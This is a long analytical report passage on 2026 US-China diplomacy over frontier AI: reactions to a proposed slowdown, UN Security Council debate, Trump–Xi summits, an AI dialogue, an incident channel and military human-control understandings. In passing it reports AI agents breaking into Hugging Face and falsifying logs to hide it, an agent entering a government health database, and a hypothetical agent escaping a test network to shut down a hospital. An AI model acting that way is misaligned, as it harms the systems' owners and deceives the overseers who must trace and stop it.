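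The ministry was replying to three American security agencies, which had accused Chinese companies the previous day of distilling American models on an industrial scale. OhmyNews reported that the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The ministry called distillation a normal, neutral technique and said American companies had used it heavily on Chinese models. It accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power, and promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

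The statement is good evidence of how Beijing would regard Amodei's proposals, although it wasn't a reply to him. He wanted a crackdown on distillation, which the ministry had just defended. The ministry also said China was willing to discuss AI's risks constructively in talks between the two governments, on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. Beijing apparently didn't want the dispute over distillation to end those talks.

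#### The state newspaper and the security minister

The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, was much harsher than Guo. Its 13 September editorial called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Two days later it accused Amodei of using public safety as cover for Anthropic's commercial interests, Lianhe Zaobao reported. It also gathered criticism from Chinese researchers, including Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, according to Stan.

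The paper is useful for its reasoning, because Guo gave almost none. But it often takes a more aggressive line than Chinese diplomats do, so it is weaker evidence of what the government would accept in a negotiation.

The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, also published an article on AI. He outranks any spokesperson, but the accounts of his article don't present it as an answer to Amodei. The Los Angeles Times reported that he called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes what is probably the same article, dates it to 13 September, and says the official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. Much like Guo, he was worried about both AI and American control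 of it.

### Did Beijing reject a slowdown, or only this one?

Guo's replies read more like a refusal to support a plan meant to keep China behind than a refusal to slow AI down. He objected to confrontation between countries and to solutions that one country or company devises alone, but he never said that slowing down would be wrong or unnecessary. The Global Times also concentrated on the containment measures. OhmyNews concluded that China was objecting to an American company writing the rules on AI's pace, rather than to limiting that pace.

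Any Chinese government would have had trouble endorsing this plan, because if both countries agreed to slow down while the chip controls stayed in place, China would be formally accepting a position behind the United States. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like while Washington restricted China's access to frontier compute.

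Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, gave Lianhe Zaobao a more careful version of the objection. He thought Amodei's measures could be justified on security and intellectual property grounds, but would become competition policy if each were judged by whether it delayed Chinese progress. He said the two countries agreed that safety matters but disagreed about who defines the safety rules and how safety relates to development. He thought they could still cooperate usefully if they started with limited, verifiable risks that neither side wanted.

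However, it doesn't follow that Beijing would accept a fairer plan. Guo didn't say that China would consider slowing down if the United States lifted its chip controls, even when Bloomberg gave him a second chance. Saying so would have done him little harm and would have embarrassed Washington. Chinese policy documents mostly ask for faster development, and Chinese companies have a lot to lose from a pause. In the week before the essay, their models handled almost half of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, according to figures in OhmyNews.

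Guo's replies show at most that Beijing rejected this plan. They are weak evidence that it would refuse a slowdown on equal terms, and no evidence that it would accept one. A spokesperson who avoids a question may be hiding a refusal, protecting a negotiating position before a summit, or working without instructions because the leadership hasn't decided. Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington ten days later, so Guo had good reason not to commit either way.

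### Trump's replies

Reporters in Ireland asked Trump on 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down. He said that guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were promoting fears of things that weren't going to happen, according to Lianhe Zaobao, citing the Wall Street Journal. He also said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins."

On 14 September he rejected the proposal for the second time in two days, in stronger terms. KPBS reported that he described the efforts to make his administration slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

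He gave the same answer in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, where he also announced the change from "AI" to "SI". According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all" and said he would not "stifle growth" in a technology that might be bigger than the internet. He claimed that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and promised to keep it that way. His one concession was that the government would monitor the technology and could use its existing law enforcement powers if needed.

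Trump gave two reasons against slowing AI. The first was that China would win if the United States slowed down. A treaty that held both countries to the same limit would address that objection if each side could verify the other's compliance. The second was that the disasters people warn about won't happen, and even a verified treaty wouldn't address that. It is unclear from his speeches which reason matters more to him, but he mentioned the race with China in all three.

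Trump's words are better evidence of American policy than Guo's are of China's, because Trump is the president. But he was rejecting a slowdown that Americans would begin alone. In these exchanges, nobody publicly asked him whether he would sign an equal limit with Xi.

Amodei had tried to make his plan acceptable in Washington by protecting the American lead. Beijing attacked that protection, and Trump still concluded that the plan would help China.

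### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and called a ministerial meeting on AI for the day after Trump's speech. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The UN's scientific panel had just published an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

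Four outside speakers briefed the Council, and most of their proposals were milder than a slowdown (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Amodei proposed a narrow agreement not to use AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Yoshua Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the scientific panel, asked for a shared system for reporting incidents and for agreements promoting AI that is safe by design. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted more open-source AI and warned against making decisions out of fear.

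Altman came closest to proposing a limit on development. He said companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. This would be a real restriction if an outside body judged the evidence, and for superintelligence it might amount to a ban for some years. If each company judged its own evidence, it would be much the same as the promise that companies made in Seoul in 2024.

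France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua, and he urged states to write common rules within the UN. His appeal did not mention China or export controls, so it is a better test of Beijing's attitude than Amodei's essay.

#### Kratsios on a pause

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said it "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for superintelligence, by which the administration means AI in general. He told the Council that the American government had already acted to keep frontier AI advancing safely by working with developers to test new models, setting up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of security flaws, and clarifying how existing laws apply to harmful uses, MeriTalk reported.

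According to the Turkish outlet A News, he also explicitly rejected a pause, arguing that these steps made it unnecessary to halt frontier development or restrict it through new international bodies. This went further than his remarks at the UN a year earlier, when he objected to central control and to worries about existential risk. His prepared speech to the Council is the clearest official American answer to the calls for a slowdown, and it carries more weight than Trump's remarks to reporters.

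Kratsios wanted each country to write its own laws rather than answer to a global regulator. "You should do the same for your people," he told the other members. He wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). This approach would let the country with the most powerful developers decide how powerful their systems become, even though other countries would share the consequences if a system escaped control.

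Like his speech in New Delhi, his attack on a "globalist scheme" doesn't rule out a deal between Washington and Beijing. But he made his argument against a pause separately, and it would apply equally to a pause between only two countries.

#### What Fu Cong asked for

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, took a very different view of international governance, and the Center on International Cooperation describes the United States and China as answering from opposite positions. The week before, Guo had stated China's official position that all countries should build a global framework based on broad consensus. The table lists what Fu asked for, according to news reports, and whether each request would limit how capable an AI system may become.

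| Request | Would it limit capability? |
|---|---|
| Equal emphasis on development and security | no |
| Stronger regulatory frameworks | only if the rules included a ceiling; none is mentioned |
| Emergency response mechanisms | no; they deal with an incident after it starts |
| Cooperation across borders | no |
| An end to exclusive blocs and technology monopolies | no; it could give China more chips |
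| Each country's right to choose its own AI products | no |
| More open-source technology and exchange | no; it would make a cap harder to enforce |
| Caution with military AI, without arms races or indiscriminate attacks | not directly; mostly a use limit |
| Human beings keep the final decision | no; a use limit |

Fu Cong, China's permanent representative to the United Nations, said that AI shouldn't become a "game for rich countries and rich people" and that exclusive circles would leave the world with incompatible systems. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported these remarks, along with his comments on military AI, in *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News reported the requests for regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported his comments on open source and the right to choose.

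None of these requests would by itself limit capability. Only the request for stronger regulation could easily lead to a cap, and it could just as easily lead to labels on fake videos. The request about final decisions is in the passage on military AI, so it doesn't restrict what laboratories may train. None of the requests addresses Barrot's point that development should go no faster than people's ability to control it. Barrot hadn't tied that idea to containing China, so its absence is modest evidence that Beijing's reluctance to discuss pace went beyond its dislike of Amodei's terms.

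Fu's speech was nonetheless more favourable to international rules than Kratsios's. The emergency mechanisms could help limit the damage if a system escaped control, and negotiators could use a common regulatory framework to introduce stricter rules later. Russia told the Council that each country should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, a position closer to that of the United States than to China's.

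The call for consensus also makes China's position less demanding than it sounds. If a framework needs every major power's agreement, China can refuse any clause that would restrict its own developers. The United States can do the same, and Kratsios had just told the Council that it would reject the idea of a global framework altogether. Beijing could therefore support a framework in September 2026 without much risk of having to comply with one soon.

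## The Trump–Xi meetings and the AI dialogue of 2026

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington began on 23 September 2026, the day Michael Kratsios and Fu Cong set out opposite views of global AI governance at the UN Security Council. Trump and Xi were discussing AI with each other at the time. They had already met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and in Beijing in May 2026, and they met again in Shenzhen in November.

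| Meeting | American account of AI | Chinese account of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Busan, 30 October 2025 | no agreement on AI | one mention, in a list of promising areas for cooperation |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | agreement to hold talks between the governments |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | an "SI" dialogue and an incident channel | an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
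| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | humans involved in major military decisions; "joint guardrails" | closer communication on AI's risks; AI always under human control |

The two governments published nearly the same words about the Washington meeting, so the American and Chinese accounts of it match most closely. The accounts differ most on the Shenzhen meeting, where the strongest claims come only from American officials speaking to reporters.

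### Busan, October 2025

In Busan the presidents were mainly trying to calm a trade war. According to CBS News' *On the heels of trade war truce with China*, Trump later described a one-year deal in which the United States would lower tariffs and China would sell it rare earths and resume buying American farm goods. The deal he described did not include AI.

Chinese officials also concentrated on trade. Asked about rare earths and tariffs, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington to carry out what the presidents had agreed (People's Daily, *Pressure won't resolve issues*). China's readout of the meeting listed AI, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease as areas with good prospects for cooperation, but it announced no talks on AI.

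Some unofficial talks had gone further. American and Chinese experts ended a dialogue on the digital economy on the day the presidents met. Their consensus text, published by the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025), describes AI as posing "systemic risks that no single country can address alone". They also agreed that both countries see AI as a core source of future competitiveness. The experts could not commit either government, but they argued for official cooperation about six months before the presidents agreed to talks.

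### Beijing, May 2026

A week before Trump's visit to Beijing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, as Fudan University noted. Bessent was already handling trade negotiations with China. Giving him AI as well made it easier to raise the subject at the highest level, but also easier for a quarrel over tariffs or chips to interrupt the dialogue.

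On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, and he called their exchanges on the subject constructive, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He wanted the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance. The South China Morning Post (2026) linked the decision to growing concern in both countries about misuse of powerful AI systems.

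Bessent described a narrower purpose of keeping powerful models from reaching non-state actors such as terrorist groups. The two governments could agree on that fairly easily, because each could keep such models for itself. Guo gave no agenda, so it was unclear whether Beijing had accepted Bessent's.

The dialogue was still a proposal in mid-July, when MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* for keeping it modest. They wanted the two countries to exchange technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without arms control-style bargaining. The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. They also wanted each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, since the 2024 Geneva talks had stalled.

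Leaving chips out would probably have helped the talks start, but it would also have removed much of Beijing's reason to offer anything, because chips are what China most wants from the United States in AI.

### Washington, September 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again just before Xi's visit, alongside trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent used those meetings mainly to work on an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack.

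Trump kept expectations low before the summit, writing that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claiming that China's position was the same. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's more measured remarks at the White House on 24 September. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". He had included the same principle in his 2023 Initiative, and neither statement provides a way to test whether a developer meets it.

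Late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
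| Status | the countries "established" it | the two sides agreed on establishing it |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | agreed to establish one | agreed to establish one |

The passages are so similar that negotiators must have settled most of the wording together, as they apparently did for the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. The evidence that China agreed to the talks and the channel therefore does not come only from Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reported the talks and the channel to Chinese and foreign readers, but did not mention "super intelligence".

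The commitment is small. The two governments could exchange views for years without reaching a conclusion, and "risks and benefits" could cover almost anything, from a model that copies itself to software that analyzes X-rays. Neither passage specifies which officials would attend or how often they would meet.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit overall, though analysts valued the new working groups because such groups might keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on crisis communication between their armed forces. Trump said that weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", so he evidently didn't see the dialogue as a way to slow AI down.

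Guo welcomed the dialogue on 28 September as an "important pathway" for global AI governance, but he still wanted the UN to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Bessent's possible subjects still included non-state actors getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as they had in May, but he now added protocols for dealing with autonomous agents that nobody can control. The Hugging Face break-in had happened in between and may explain the addition.

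#### What Beijing said about "super intelligence"

Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry's unnamed spokesperson added that AI was still developing and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus.

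That is a polite way to avoid agreeing, since people don't seek a consensus they already have. China's own text kept "AI" throughout. The name itself matters little, but American officials presented Xi's courtesy as an agreement that Beijing didn't confirm, which is a reason for caution about their accounts of what he accepted in Shenzhen.

### How a warning would have to travel

The two governments agreed to create an incident channel without explaining publicly how it would work. To see the difficulties, suppose a company in Shanghai is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a closed network. The agent escapes, reaches a hospital's computers in Ohio and shuts them down.

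The company would first have to notice what had happened and realise that its own agent was responsible, which can take a while. OpenAI says that its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and that it did not conclude they were the likely culprits until 20 July. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. The hospital in Ohio might well know about the damage several days before anyone in Shanghai knew the cause.

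The company would then have to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules are patchy. Since November 2025 China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules mainly protect networks in China. If the company were in San Francisco and the hospital in Chengdu, a California law would require the company to report some kinds of frontier AI incident, usually within 15 days. The report would go to the state's emergency office, which has no authority to warn Beijing, and 15 days is far too long for a hospital without working computers.

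Next, an official would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report abroad. Triolo suggested a fairly low threshold, an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Ohio case would meet both tests. But if the agent had only read some files at an American bank, Triolo's test would require a warning, while Chan's probably wouldn't.

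AI agents may soon trespass on foreign networks so often that a low threshold for sending messages would produce a steady stream of them, and officials would stop treating them as urgent. A high threshold would reserve the channel for real emergencies, but the other government would often learn of an incident only after the damage was done. The two governments haven't published a threshold. Berkowitz also found it unclear what they would tell each other.

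A useful message would cover what the agent did, whether it was still running, and how to recognise and block it. The last part would help the hospital most, but a government would be least willing to send it, because details of how an agent got in could reveal what the company's model can do or show the other side a weakness it could exploit elsewhere. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well both governments protect such information.

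Triolo expected that each side would also need technical staff to send and receive the messages, perhaps in existing AI safety bodies. In the United States the obvious candidate is CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, so Chinese officials might hesitate to tell it about a Chinese model's failures. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought both leaders should be told quickly about an incident involving nuclear command systems.

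Finally, the Americans would have to believe the message. Sisson divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The two would look the same from inside the hospital, and a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. A warning would be more convincing if it came before the victims traced the source and included a working method for stopping the agent, because an attacker would have little reason to offer either.

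A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon.

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel, but they published no start date, no criteria for when to use it and no commitment to use it. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was much more specific. It obliged each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. That trigger was reasonably clear, and the two governments already had a hotline, set up in 1963.

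The channel could still grow into something like the 1971 arrangement. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He thought the United States was ahead in AI but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which made both sides wary. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

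### Bessent's speech, and whether the dialogue has met

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said the two countries had established the dialogue at Trump's direction. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before companies release them and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command" of AI.

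Testing before release is the most concrete subject that either government has named for the talks. An American team might, for example, explain how it checks whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, and Chinese researchers might use that to improve their own tests. But sharing tests would not commit either government to a common pass mark, or to stopping a company from releasing a model that failed. The tests would also usually take place after the company had trained the model and its own staff could use it.

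"Human judgment" is vaguer. Bessent applied it to AI in general, so he seems to have meant more than weapons, and there he sounded quite close to Xi. He didn't explain what companies would have to do differently.

Bessent's wording suggests that most of this had not yet happened, despite Sputnik's headline. He "expected" the exchanges on testing and said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel.

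Whether the dialogue has met depends partly on what counts as a meeting. Both governments called the November session the "next" one, so they presumably count the AI talks before Xi's September visit as the first, but Yeni Şafak described the November session as the inaugural one. VOA expected it to take place around the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The presidents discussed AI at the summit, but that discussion was separate from the session the two governments had scheduled for officials.

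As far as the public record shows, the two sides talked about AI in September, before the dialogue had a name. No report of a formal session under that name had appeared by late November. Officials may have met privately, or the session may have been delayed.

Experts hadn't expected much from it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson didn't expect major breakthroughs in November but thought the two countries could build on even a modest agreement.

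### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump sounded more open to safety rules shortly before his trip to Asia. He told the CBS programme 60 Minutes, "I don't mind guardrails," but didn't want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He wrongly said China had no such restrictions. Chinese companies must register public chatbots and have them assessed. It would have been more accurate to say that China has no cap on frontier development.

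*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Three days earlier, Washington had restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies, and the dispute caused tension in an otherwise very friendly visit.

#### The Chinese account

Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), includes the same points.

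The Chinese readout also recorded a promise by both sides to cooperate more on AI and drug control, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two sides would write an action plan for the whole relationship, though the reports do not indicate that it will have a chapter on AI. Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, told the Global Times that officials on both sides now needed to put the presidents' earlier understandings into practice.

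None of this mentions military decisions.

#### Bessent's account

The White House had not published its own readout by 20 November, so the American account comes from what Bessent and Trump told journalists. On that day Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement about military AI, one of the main achievements of the trip. He described it in several ways during the interview, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, and a Reuters report that AsiaOne carried:

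- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These descriptions differ a lot in scope. The first covers every military decision, down to a drone choosing its route. The second covers only major actions, but seems to apply to them from beginning to end. The third could apply only to the launch. Suppose a general approves an air campaign on Monday, and software then chooses and attacks 300 targets by Thursday without asking anyone. The campaign would satisfy the third description, because a human was involved in launching it, but it would breach the first and probably the second.

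Bessent also spoke of humans being "involved", which is a weaker standard than the "human control" that Xi and Biden affirmed for nuclear decisions in 2024. An officer who glances at a screen and presses a button would meet it. But the new understanding covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons.

Beijing had not confirmed the agreement by late November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it wasn't in any written statement released after the talks. Frudd reported that the White House didn't answer when The Epoch Times asked about it.

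Still, Bessent probably didn't invent it. Fu Cong had told the Security Council in September that humans should keep the final decision in military AI, so Xi could easily have said something similar to Trump. Xinhua may have left out the military part, much as China's main readout in 2024 left out the leaders' wider remarks on military AI. Or Xi may have spoken only generally about human control, and Bessent may have applied his words to war. Without a Chinese text, nobody outside the room can tell which of Bessent's three versions Xi accepted, if any.

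Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would have to settle which operations count as major and how much a person must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than an enemy can. He agreed with the idea behind the understanding, but warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also thought researchers had developed too few concrete scenarios in which an AI mistake could start or prolong a war.

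The US armed forces are also moving towards more autonomy. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reported. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in the use of such systems, but neither has passed. The new command could comply with everything Bessent described as long as a person approved each major operation.

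Bessent treated the understanding as separate from the question of how powerful AI should become. When CNBC asked how the two countries could cooperate on military AI while racing each other, he called these "two very different" matters and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." By his account, the presidents agreed to a limit on how AI is used but none on its development.

#### "Minimum guardrails" and "joint guardrails"

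On the day of the meeting, news sites ran headlines that Trump and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. One was *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from BigGo Finance, which mostly repackages other outlets' news. The claim traces to an interview Trump gave to NBC that day, and Reuters reported the same remarks.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had talked about AI and thought it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions. The remark is reliably sourced, but there is no list of guardrails behind it. It was also looser than the headlines, and the phrase they used may not be his exact words.

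Trump went a little further at the White House the next day. Joking about the new name, he said AI "may be too super", and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). KJZZ described this as a change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. It gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. It also said Trump was under pressure at home over a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

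In a Fox News interview after the summit, Trump said both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, according to Frudd. He wouldn't accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A cap low enough to stop the next generation of models would very likely cause losses on that scale, because investors have valued AI companies on the expectation that their models will keep improving. Rules on testing or incident reporting could avoid such losses.

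The Chinese readout supports part of Trump's account, since it records a promise of more cooperation on AI. It doesn't mention guardrails or regulations, and Xi has not publicly repeated the account.

#### The speech to APEC

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI "or anything to control or stifle SI", and that "we won't allow that to happen", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He also said that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which people had to manage very carefully, A News reported.

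This is hard to reconcile with joint guardrails, which would presumably involve some control. Most likely, Trump objects to rules from international bodies but is willing to make some directly with Xi. The phrase "the two of us" supports this reading, as does his administration's earlier pattern of attacking the UN process while talking to Beijing. But his objection to "anything to control or stifle SI" wasn't limited to international bodies and, taken literally, would also rule out a strict bilateral agreement.

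Trump's remarks may not reflect his policy. He was speaking to a room of leaders about growth, and he often goes further than his policy does, both for and against controls. On 19 and 20 November he opposed controls, welcomed guardrails and promised moderate regulation, but produced no text. Until he and Xi sign one, people can cite his remarks either for or against limits.

### The six questions

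By late November 2026, both governments had confirmed the dialogue and incident channel in writing. Only the American side had described the other two parts of the arrangement.

| Question | Dialogue and incident channel | Understanding on military decisions | Joint guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | nobody; the two governments agreed to talk and to set up a channel | nobody legally; it concerns the two armed forces | unclear |
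| Does it limit development or use? | neither | use, as Bessent described it | unclear |
| Threshold | none published for an incident | "major" actions, undefined | none |
| Checks on compliance | none | none | none |
| Legal force | political commitment | an oral understanding that Beijing has not confirmed | a stated intention |
| Leaving | either side could stop attending or answering | no procedure | nothing to leave yet |

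None of the columns mentions companies. The dialogue and the channel would depend on information that OpenAI, DeepSeek and their competitors hold, but neither government promised to make these companies provide it. This matters less for the military understanding, because armed forces answer directly to their governments.

The incident channel would be the easiest part to make more concrete. The two governments could name a contact point, agree on one or two triggers and send a test message without revealing much about their models or giving up any lead. They could then find out whether their own companies report incidents quickly enough for the channel to be useful.

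### The G20 meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort near Miami. The tariff cuts they have discussed and the future of the trade truce, which expires in January, would apparently be left to that meeting, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

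Reports of the plans for Miami don't mention a text on AI. The presidents could approve one there if their officials draft it in time, but chips may come up first. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures over the November rule on renting chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls, and that Xi's team would have to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's administration before the summit.

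## Competing explanations of each government's position on a cap

Neither the United States nor China has had to accept or reject a cap on frontier AI. Their refusals, signatures and speeches therefore fit several explanations, which imply very different responses from each government to a serious offer.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| China would accept limits that bound the United States equally | Beijing says which equal terms it would take |
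| China won't accept a limit that freezes it in second place | it opposes slowdowns that leave chip controls in place, and minds less as it catches up |
| China talks about governance because talk costs nothing and wins influence | it supports vague texts and avoids specific ones |
| American refusal belongs to the Trump administration | Washington gave a different answer before January 2025 |
| American refusal follows from holding the lead | both presidents gave the same answer, and wanted limits mainly for China |
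| The United States objects to international bodies, and would deal with Beijing directly | the two governments agree on things that Washington rejects at the UN |

Several of these can be true at once, and some analysts combine them.

### Would China accept equal limits?

The most hopeful view of China comes mainly from people who want a halt. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), MIRI, a Californian non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, treats Chinese warnings about AI as a sign that Beijing might coordinate with others. The paper quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction.

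These scientists can't commit the government, but the state press does publish such arguments. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", is an interview with Zeng by a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. China Daily noted that the views weren't necessarily its own. The interview suggests that people in China are allowed to argue publicly for a slower pace, but it doesn't show that the leadership agrees with them.

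Xi Jinping has been more guarded. He gave one of the four parts of his July 2026 speech in Shanghai to AI safety, as Tsinghua University researcher Xiao Qian pointed out in an article for the university's security studies centre, CISS. Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A government would need most of these to enforce a cap, but it would also need them just to catch hackers.

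Cai Cuihong of Fudan University comes closest to stating the terms on which China might cooperate. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, she wants reciprocity and says China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. She asks for an equal exchange of information, such as incident reports, test methods and ways to detect fakes, but doesn't mention there both countries stopping at the same point. She also doesn't want global governance to become a closed club of a few technological powers, a concern that a cap agreed between two of them would raise.

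China's Foreign Ministry avoided the question of pace in September. This doesn't prove that Beijing would refuse an equal limit, but nothing on the public record supports the view that it would accept one.

### Second place

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wrote in *Triumph or Procrastination?*, a War on the Rocks collection of expert reactions to the September summit, that China suspects American safety talk is a way to lock it into second place. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing a "tech chokepoint" over it.

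The September exchanges fit this explanation well. Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown that would keep China behind, and Beijing attacked that part specifically. But whether a cap would keep China in second place depends on its design.

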